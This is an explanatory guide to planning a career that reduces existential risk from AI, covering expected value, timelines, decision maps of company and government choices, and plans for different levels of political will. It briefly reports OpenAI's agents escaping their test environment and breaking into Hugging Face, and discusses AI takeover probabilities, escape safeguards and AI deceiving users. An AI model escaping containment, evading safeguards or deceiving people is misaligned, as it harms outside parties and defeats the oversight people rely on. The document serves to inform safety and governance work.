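# How to plan a career that reduces existential risk from AI, when the future is uncertain and a few institutions decide

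## What an impact plan is and why it differs from a job search

Career planning for AI risk means choosing work by its likely effect on whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe. The people who do it include machine learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers, security engineers and office managers. They have to plan without knowing how fast AI will advance, and most of the important decisions belong to governments and a few frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An impact plan is one person's written explanation of how their work would lower the risk, either by changing a decision or by producing a technical result that somebody would use.

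An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares two nuclear wars in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 guide. One kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, and the other kills everybody. For people alive today, the second war is about 1% worse, but it is vastly worse if you also count the generations that would never live.

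*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) describes two ways AI could cause such a loss. Humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a dangerous group could use AI to take and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People still disagree about how likely these outcomes are, and Todd accepts that AI might become superb at something like mathematics and still hardly speed up economic growth. Few people are working on the problem. Todd estimates that around 1,000 work on alignment and control, which means giving AI systems the aims their makers intend and keeping them in check. Qureshi, who counts a wider set of AI problems, estimates a few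 thousand.

### The terms a planner needs

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cold Takes' *Expected value* gives the example of a scratch card with an 80% chance of paying nothing, a 15% chance of $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The card is worth about 75 cents, and ten of those cents come from the top prize, which almost no buyer will win. Work on AI risk often has a similarly small chance of a very large benefit, so a plan that will probably change nothing can still be a good plan. 80,000 Hours relies on this idea in its career advice, but according to its *Expected value*, little of its work involves explicit estimates of the impact of different careers. It looks for good proxies for impact instead.

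Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher finds a flaw in a company's safety test in March, and a colleague would have found it in June, her counterfactual impact is that the company gets a better test three months sooner. Her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, is high.

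Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do a kind of work compared with others who might do it. In 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series*, a person's total impact is the average impact of an option multiplied by their fit with it. Suppose the average worker achieves 10 units of impact on one path and 6 on another. Someone who is half as good as average on the first path and one and a half times as good as average on the second would achieve 5 units on the first and 9 on the second.

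Career capital is the skills, knowledge, contacts, reputation and savings that let a person do more later. For example, a junior official who spends two years learning how a ministry drafts technical standards can do work in her third year that she could not have done in her first.

Leverage is how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome in a particular scenario or period. A month spent writing detailed comments on a rule has more leverage while the regulator is still drafting it than after it becomes law.

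Timelines are a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by 2033 and an 80% chance by 2045. A forecast needs a stated level because two people who seem to disagree about dates are often forecasting different things.

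### Where the advice came from

Much of this vocabulary reached career planning through 80,000 Hours. In its *Why read this guide?*, Todd describes a lunchtime seminar at Oxford where the ethicist Toby Ord presented the cost of saving lives in different countries. The cheapest interventions, such as childhood vaccination, saved lives at a tiny fraction of what rich countries pay. Todd reasoned that if ways of helping differ that much in effectiveness, careers do too. He and William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, gave a lecture on the idea in 2011. Five of the thirty or so people there decided to change what they would do with their lives, and several asked for an organisation. 80,000 Hours is named after the length of a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

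The method that grew out of this is to choose a problem, then a path, then a job. 80,000 Hours' *Planning a high-impact career* treats impact as the product of how pressing the problem is, how much the person can contribute to it and how well the person fits the work. The choice of problem may matter most because problems differ so much in size and neglect. In August 2026 the organisation's home page, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, still offered the same sequence: decide which problems to focus on, find and compare jobs that tackle them, and get into one.

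The advice within those steps has changed more. 80,000 Hours once told undecided people to build flexible career capital, useful almost anywhere. It later put more weight on whatever is most useful in the highest-impact jobs, according to EA Forum's *Career capital*. (EA is short for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.) Not everyone begins with problems and paths. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has focused mostly on aptitudes, meaning things a person can get good at across many roles and causes, according to EA Forum's *Career choice*.

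80,000 Hours has ranked AI first on its list of problems since 2016, but it went on covering global health, farm animals, nuclear weapons and other topics. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means, roughly, AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks. The organisation thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, saw few people working on the risks, and believed there was still time to have influence before laws and norms became fixed. It planned to keep older material online but do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI.

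80,000 Hours described the change as a bet that might fail, and added that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. A reader replied that a trusted adviser covering many causes would be hard to rebuild, and that if transformative AI really was five years away, the world needed its nuclear and biosecurity specialists at their best whether or not they believed in short timelines. 80,000 Hours accepted that these drawbacks were real but judged that playing down its own sense of urgency would be worse. It is the best-known source of advice in the field, and what it covers now reflects a view about timelines, so a planner who uses it ought to check whether they share that view.

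The rewritten guide, which Penguin published as a book in late May 2026, is broader than the new strategy. 80,000 Hours calls it a cause-agnostic introduction, with new chapters on AI risks, skills for an AI future and making career decisions. Some people suggested the title "20,000 Hours" because AGI might arrive soon, but the organisation kept the old name, partly because it does not consider short timelines certain.

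More than 3,000 readers have told 80,000 Hours that they changed career path because of its advice. That figure doesn't measure whether those changes reduced risk.

### Why an ordinary career plan is a poor guide here

Standard career planning assumes a long working life in which the benefits of early preparation come late. *Planning a high-impact career* puts most people's peak productivity between the ages of 40 and 60 and notes that strong skills can take ten years or more to develop. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* divides a career into exploring (typically ages 18 to 24), building career capital (24 to 34) and deploying it (34 onwards). Someone aged 22 at the end of 2026 who kept to those ages would start deploying in 2038. If the decisions that settle the outcome fall in the next three years, she will still be preparing when they are made, but if they are spread over thirty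 years, rushing into the first relevant job could keep her from reaching most of her potential.

Todd allows for this, since a person with a very short time horizon can go straight to deploying. But that choice depends on the time horizon, and forecasts of it have changed a lot. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to five by the time Todd wrote the guide. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* describes two errors: neglecting to invest in oneself, and spending years on credentials when one could already do useful work. Which error is worse depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd dealt with this uncertainty by considering three scenarios, ranging from automated AI research within a couple of years to a plateau of several decades.

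The other difficulty is that the planner usually works outside the institutions that decide. The method of problem, path and job was developed around global health, where work leads fairly directly to benefits. GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, and a donor or a logistics manager can help save more lives without first persuading a chief executive. In AI, by contrast, a researcher may invent a good way to catch an AI system deceiving its users, but the risk stays the same until a company runs the test on its own models and acts on the results.

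It is also not enough for the people in charge to accept the danger. Three chief executives signed the 2023 statement, and their companies have kept building more capable systems. Todd said in the interview that a pause of even a year or two would be really helpful if AI began to accelerate its own development, but he thought there was a good chance that the companies would not pause by themselves. The planner therefore has to consider what other people will decide and when they will decide it, because even someone with exactly the right skills can arrive a year after the decision has been made.

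### A chain of effects against a list of titles

A job search ends when somebody makes an offer, and it usually begins with a list of attractive titles. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* links to nine AI-focused career paths, including technical safety research, governance and policy, security, hardware and grantmaking. Such a list helps people notice options, but they can't choose from it alone, because each title covers some jobs that would lower the risk and others that would not affect it. The people who draw up the lists agree. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the rankings are meant to help people brainstorm, and that an all-considered list of the best careers for everyone is not possible. In a later episode, Alex Lawsen included simply picking the top-ranked option in his list of career mistakes.

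METR measures what AI systems can do. In the May interview, Todd said it was doing the most useful work in the world on tracking how close AI is to automating AI research. He also said its staff had described about thirty excellent projects, of which they could do only one or two in the next quarter. A job seeker might look no further than the fact that METR seems a good employer with plenty of work to do.

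An impact plan continues past getting the job to the effect the work is meant to have. For a researcher who plans to build a better measurement, that takes three steps. She has to build it, someone in a company or government has to take it seriously, and that person has to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as delay a release or pay for a safeguard. If each step has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the plan has a one in eight chance of working. Writing out the steps also shows which one most needs work. If the measurements are already good but no official understands them, explaining them inside a ministry may be more valuable than building another, even if the job has a much less interesting title.

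A written impact plan should identify a decision or a technical result, who will make the decision or use the result, and roughly when. It should also describe what the person writing it would contribute and why that would otherwise be missing. The employer can be added afterwards and may change several times.

Careers are hard to predict, which is a fair objection to planning one this way. Todd warns in *How to make your career plan* that long-term planning can fix people on one path, and many of those he has advised would never have guessed the job they ended up in. He recommends choosing a set of problems and types of role broad enough that the plan doesn't depend on any one vacancy. His main example is Megan Cansfield, who majored in Chinese studies and wanted eventually to advise the people who negotiate international agreements on AI. She saw an advertisement for a job analysing Chinese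 social media at the US embassy in Beijing, and got it. In 2024 she was advising the US cybersecurity agency on working with other countries, and in 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

Those posts had very different titles, but she hoped to influence the same decision throughout, which gave her a way to judge each opening. Her case suggests that a plan built around a decision can survive surprises that would ruin one built around a job. But it is a single case, chosen by an organisation with a reason to pick a good one, and it doesn't show that she changed the text of any agreement.

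The planner first identifies the decisions that matter, who makes them, and when they are likely to be made. She then lists pieces of work that would help, estimates what one more person would change, and chooses a position inside or outside an AI company. Before committing, she checks whether the work could achieve nothing or do harm. After that, she tests the plan on a small scale, writes it down, and revises it as things change.

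## Mapping which decisions matter and who makes them

A decision map is a list of the decisions likely to shape how advanced AI turns out. The planner notes who makes each decision, what has influenced those people before, and what they would need to decide better. Frontier AI companies decide when to train a model, whether to release it or pause, and how much money, staff and computing power to spend on safety. Governments decide what the law requires of those companies and whether to seek agreements with other countries. The planner uses the map to find something these people need that nobody is supplying.

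### Filling in one row

A recent decision at Anthropic makes a good first row. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if necessary.

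Anthropic's leaders decide when to start pretraining, though a planner would want to know which of them decide and who argued for waiting. The leaders responded to a gap between the company's existing security and alignment and the standard they wanted to meet. Somebody had to set that standard, measure how far the company fell short, and close the gap. A security engineer could help close it, and a researcher who builds alignment tests could help measure it.

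The same procedure works for other decisions:

1. Write the decision as a question that somebody will have to answer, such as "Do we start training in November or in January?" "AI regulation" is too vague, because nobody ever decides it.
2. Name the person or committee who will answer the question, and anyone who can overrule them.
3. Record what those people have responded to in the past. Their actions are better evidence than their speeches.
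4. Ask what would help them choose better, such as a measurement, a cheaper safeguard or a draft law. Cross out whatever other people are already providing.

The names go out of date quickly. OpenAI had a Preparedness team that assessed whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post from the campaign group ControlAI, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dismantled the team. The company had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Anyone who had been writing tests for that team would have had to find out who now made those assessments.

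For the third step, there is some evidence that incidents can change what companies do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

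Competition for staff may matter too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a candidate with several offers has a little influence before she starts work. But he is describing the benefits of his own company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good cultural fit, which would give rival companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,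 as well as to copy its safety practices.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

The companies still decide when to train and release their models, but their leaders have begun asking for limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His November essay outlines a law that would make companies do some of this:

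- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
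- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It has brought in embedded evaluators, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The training delay is another such step, although one forecasting group's model suggests it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

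That group is the AI Futures Project, and its response to the essay bears on the fourth step of the map. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government power to block a model. But he expects officials to face disputed judgment calls every time, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. So the work that would support "pacing" depends on which version of the law a person favors. Someone who wants Amodei's proposal to work could improve risk assessment, and someone who shares Lifland's view could work out how to measure and cap research computing.

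OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

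A limit has to be set in terms of something measurable, and a week earlier Pachocki had suggested relying partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if the companies can agree on numbers. But a limit that can be loosened will hold a company back only if someone outside the company decides when to loosen it, and a planner who likes the proposal should ask who that would be.

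Amodei needs Congress to act, and Altman and Brockman need their competitors to agree, partly because a company that slows down alone can fall behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the November essay in which Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

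US states have led on regulation so far, and Washington is debating whether federal law should override their rules. Lotz expects the balance of power there to shift soon as calls for new restrictions grow. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The White House recommended in its Accord on Super Intelligence steps similar to embedded evaluators, and it has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

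The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence that a company cannot always decide even how customers use its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

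The dispute concerns military use, so it is weaker evidence about who would decide whether to pause training. But a planner who listed only Anthropic as deciding on military use would have missed the Pentagon and the judges. Shareholders may belong on the map too, since Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay.

Part of a map for December 2026 might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What could move them | What is missing |
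|---|---|---|---|
| When to start training the next model | Company leaders | Incidents, internal standards, the positions of rivals | Tests that show whether a model meets the standard |
| How soon to use a new model for AI research | Company leaders, or an agency if Congress passes a waiting period | Fear of losing control, fear of falling behind | An agreed test of what counts as "significantly" more capable |
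| Whether to block a dangerous model | Company leaders, or a federal agency under Amodei's proposal | Outside test results, public pressure | Risk assessments that hold up in a dispute |
| Whether federal law overrides state AI laws | Congress and the president | Elections, lobbying, state officials | Wording that sets a minimum and leaves states free to do more |
| Whether to agree limits with China | The American and Chinese governments | Confidence that the other side will comply | Ways to check compliance |

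### How much political will to expect

Political will is how much time, money and speed a company or government will give up to reduce AI risk, and it affects which work is worth doing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five levels of it in October 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, is concerned with misalignment, the failure of alignment. He gives each level a plan:

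- Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for extensive investment in safety, while AI becomes more capable slowly and under control.
- Plan B requires the US government to secure a lead of one to three years, which it devotes to a focused safety effort.
- Plan C requires the leading AI company to spend its own lead, of two to nine months, on misalignment. The company aims for a quick handoff, in which AI systems take over the work of making later AI safe. Greenblatt accepts that the handoff may be "janky".
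- Plan D applies when the institution hardly cares. A small team inside the company has a limited amount of computing power, which it uses to extract useful research and to prepare for a handoff that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E applies when almost nobody is making a dedicated effort. The work it calls for is raising political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which gives company leaders and staff a critical role. Plan A is much safer, but he weighs how likely each level of political will is as well as how dangerous it would be, and an extra researcher can do little for a treaty if governments won't sign it.

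Amodei's figures suggest that American companies are a few months apart, which is about what Plan C assumes. They also suggest a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, which is shorter than the one to three years in Plan B, so the US government would have to slow China down or reach an agreement with it. A complete six-week stop would use up about 70% of a two-month lead, or 15% of a nine-month one. Anthropic gave up less than that because it delayed only its pretraining and continued other research.

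A company following Plan C also has to choose when to use the months it has. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises work by the AI Futures Project, recommends accepting some early risk of losing control to keep more time for making the handoff safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives two reasons for using the time late. More capable AI can do more of the safety research, which might otherwise take people hundreds or thousands of years. Research on weaker systems may also not apply to stronger ones, just as most safety work done before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have been wasted. The roadmap allows for an earlier pause if the company might be unable to control anything smarter. Someone planning a career therefore has reason to check whether a method would still work on the models that exist when the company slows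 down.

*Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood, describes four situations that differ in how cautious a single company is. A company in the "safety case" regime wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safeguards. A "rushed reasonable" developer cares about the danger but is in too much of a hurry to add safeguards carefully. A "rushed unreasonable" developer is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. In an "existential war", the people in charge would be as unhappy to lose to their enemy as to lose control to AI, so they take far larger risks.

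A safeguard that requires every engineer to change how they work might suit a company in the safety case regime, but a rushed and unreasonable company would soon remove it. Shlegeris therefore wants more research on methods that need little money and little cooperation. He thinks it quite likely that only a handful of staff at some leading company will care about safety, and he worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead.

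One reader of his essay found another gap by asking what a particular decision-maker would need to know. Companies keep their most important capabilities private, so a company can't easily tell whether a rival is far ahead, and it has little reason to give way. The reader suggested looking for ways a company could prove its lead without revealing its methods, together with enforceable promises to yield once a rival had done so.

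### Starting from a good ending

A planner can also start with a theory of victory, which means describing a future in which the risk from AI is low and working back through everything that must happen to get there. For example, in that future it might be impossible for any company to train a dangerous model in secret. That would require laws in the main countries, inspectors, some way to find large computing centres, and an agreement about how to deal with violators. If many people are drafting the laws but hardly anyone knows how to run an inspection, the planner has found a gap.

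Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher take a similar approach in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They describe four possible futures and the conditions each would need to end well, as *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* explains. They prefer the one they call "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

It makes sense to count the conditions each route depends on. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met and they are independent, a route with five conditions succeeds 17% of the time and a route with three succeeds 34% of the time. Two separate routes with three conditions each would give a 57% chance that at least one works. Real conditions are rarely independent. For example, a government that passes a strong law is probably also more willing to pay for inspectors.

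The map can also start from other outcomes. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* outlines five strategies: dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and co-production. Under dominance, the US government or a leading American company makes a breakthrough, such as fully automating AI research, and uses its lead to deal with safety. Someone who thinks this would end in a dictatorship will want a different map from someone who thinks it is the safest route available.

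In 2026 the AI Futures Project published the most detailed theory of victory so far, *AI 2040*, which is also called Plan A. It is much more hopeful than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, describes it as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. In the scenario, countries agree to slow AI down, and they almost entirely stop increasing its abilities around 2035, when it matches top human experts at nearly all tasks. Companies publish their algorithms, which removes much of the reason to race. The United States and China can each destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. In 2040 people hand control to AI systems that they are fairly sure will act in human interests.

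The obvious objection is that the scenario reflects hopes for good policy more than predictions. The reviewer makes this point, and adds that the gloomier *AI 2027* is closer to what its writers think most likely. Several parts of the plan also look hard to achieve. It limits the number of robots each country can build, but the reviewer sees no natural limit the two sides would agree on. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to one based on existing numbers. The plan also depends heavily on reliable lie detection, which the reviewer gives about a 70% chance of arriving in time, and secret projects might escape notice. If the deal broke down after years of growth in computing power, the resulting race could be faster than one without any deal. The reviewer is less worried by this, since people would by then know more about alignment.

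Even so, the reviewer mostly endorses the plan and thinks it is more realistic than most people believe. The reviewer considers the case for a deal about as good as the case for limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, though it is a bad sign that an actual nuclear agreement took so long. Frightening incidents might push governments towards something similar.

A theory of victory doesn't have to be the most likely future to be useful. It would be a mistake to treat *AI 2040* as a forecast and prepare as though a treaty were coming. Lifland says his group would first want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments should then try very hard to negotiate, which could lead to Plan A or to Plan S, a near-total pause of unspecified length. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless,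 and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says little about international coordination, and Lifland takes him to believe that domestic action could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. The choice between learning Mandarin and studying American administrative law depends partly on which of them is right.

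### Comparing two projects across the plans

Most people can't prepare for every plan, so they need a way to compare projects that suit different plans. Suppose a planner uses Greenblatt's levels, leaving out Plan E for simplicity, and thinks Plan D is the most likely. She could build a cheap monitoring tool that a small team could run inside a company, or develop a method for the United States and China to check each other's data centres. She scores each project on how much it would reduce the risk under each plan. All the numbers are invented.

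| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | |
| Monitoring tool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.55 |
| Data-centre checks | 60 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.80 |

If she considered only Plan D, she would build the tool, because the data-centre checks are worth nothing there. But across all the plans, the checks have a slightly higher expected value. More than 60% of that value comes from Plan A, which she thinks has a one in twenty chance of happening. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay made the same point more generally, saying that the best bet may help in only a minority of possible futures.

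But the result is easily reversed. If she lowers Plan A to 2% and raises Plan D to 53%, the tool scores 4.70 and the checks 3.00. The two projects score the same when Plan A's chance is about 4.6%, and nobody can tell a 4% chance of a treaty from a 6% chance. The score of 60 matters just as much, since reducing it to 40 would also put the tool ahead. She should ask people who know about arms control whether 60 is reasonable. If they can't say, personal fit is a better reason to choose than a difference of a quarter of a point.

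Another commenter on the same essay warned of a bias in how people choose scenarios. He had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, and he thought others neglected that possibility because it was hard to plan for. Imagining a treaty that uses one's work is much more pleasant than imagining a company that ignores it, so a planner has reason to be suspicious if her favourite project depends on the scenario with the most cooperative governments.

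Some work changes how likely each plan is. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk of takeover by 0.68 percentage points. A campaigner or an adviser to a legislator would be very unlikely to move the world from Plan E to Plan A in one step, but a shift from Plan D to Plan C could also reduce the risk a lot. The calculation assumes that the extra political will makes the world safer. Some of the difference in risk might have other causes, for instance if governments cooperate more readily in worlds where AI develops slowly anyway.

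## Weighing when the important decisions will be made

Most planners should think the important decisions could come as early as 2028 or as late as 2040, so they have to choose between starting useful work now and training first without knowing which date is right. The rule is the same as for comparing projects across Greenblatt's levels of political will, but with periods of time in place of the levels. For each period, multiply the probability that the important decisions fall in it by the difference this person could make if they did. Then add up the results:

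The value of a plan is the sum, across all periods, of the probability that the important decisions will be made in that period multiplied by the difference the plan would make in it.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes a four-step way to choose a plan when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest score.) A researcher writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. She writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of each date, and estimates how much each plan would lower the risk. She then weights each estimate by the probability of its date and works towards the plan with the highest score. The post warns against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan she already prefers.

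Taken literally, these steps call for scoring each plan only in the future it was designed for. But a plan for 2032 will probably be worth something if AGI arrives in 2042, so it is better to score every plan in every future. One reply also pointed out that someone who is certain of a date sees no value in learning more about timelines or her own ability, so a plan that assumes one date may give her nothing new to go on when she revisits it.

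### Sprint or invest

A first-year university student published a calculation of this kind, comparing two paths. The student could sprint, which meant learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment as fast as possible. Or the student could invest, by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. Short and medium timelines seemed about equally likely. The units of impact are invented:

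| | Short timelines (50%) | Medium timelines (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Sprinting scores low even if timelines are short, because the student would start behind people with more skill. Investing scores zero in that case, because everything changes before the investment becomes useful. Yet investing has seven times the expected value of sprinting. Even if the chance of short timelines is 80%, its expected value is 10, compared with 4.4 for sprinting.

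Sprinting is better by 5 if timelines are short, and investing is better by 48 if they are medium. The two paths tie when the odds of short timelines are 48 to 5, a probability of just under 91%, and sprinting is better only above that. The student thought anyone that confident about something so uncertain should be worried.

But the switching point moves a long way when the invented numbers change:

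| Assumption | Sprint (short, medium) | Invest (short, medium) | Sprint if the chance of short timelines is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's numbers | 5, 2 | 0, 50 | 91% |
| Sprinting achieves more | 20, 2 | 0, 50 | 71% |
| Investing achieves less | 5, 2 | 0, 10 | 62% |
| Both changes | 20, 2 | 0, 10 | 29% |

Both changes are plausible. Suppose the student would achieve 50 as a leading researcher, but only one in five students who try to become one succeeds. If the other four achieve little, the right number is 10. A reader who works with highly analytical people made a related objection. The most impressive people this reader had observed were drawn to their field and hadn't chosen it by calculation, and sustained work over years needs that kind of interest. Someone who picks a subject because it scores well may not stay in it long enough to achieve the 50.

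The 5 may be too low as well. People replying to *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* argued that it takes less time to become useful than most expect. A few newcomers had contributed within their first year, though they generally already knew some machine learning. Another person who replied thought that people who choose research overlook what they could do quickly in governance or outreach. One more researcher also matters more in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500, which is a reason to enter the field early.

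The student's numbers suit someone who can do little today but has a realistic chance of doing far more later. They would be wrong for an experienced security engineer. Suppose she would achieve 20 by starting now, whether timelines are short or medium. Training for three more years first would raise that to 25 if timelines are medium, but reduce it to nothing if they are short. She should start now unless she thinks the chance of short timelines is below 20%.

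### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts became much shorter in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

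Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

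The same group had been revising its forecasts all year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's views hardly changed in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Someone who chose a five-year plan in August because the forecasts had settled would have had reason to reconsider it by November.

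In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the METR report in much the same way. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

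The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the other end. It surveyed a panel of AI experts, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, had a median of 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered in April and May, before the METR report. Those differences explain some of the gap, but probably less than twenty years of it.

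Past accuracy is a reason to give the longest forecasts less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Todd also underestimated progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

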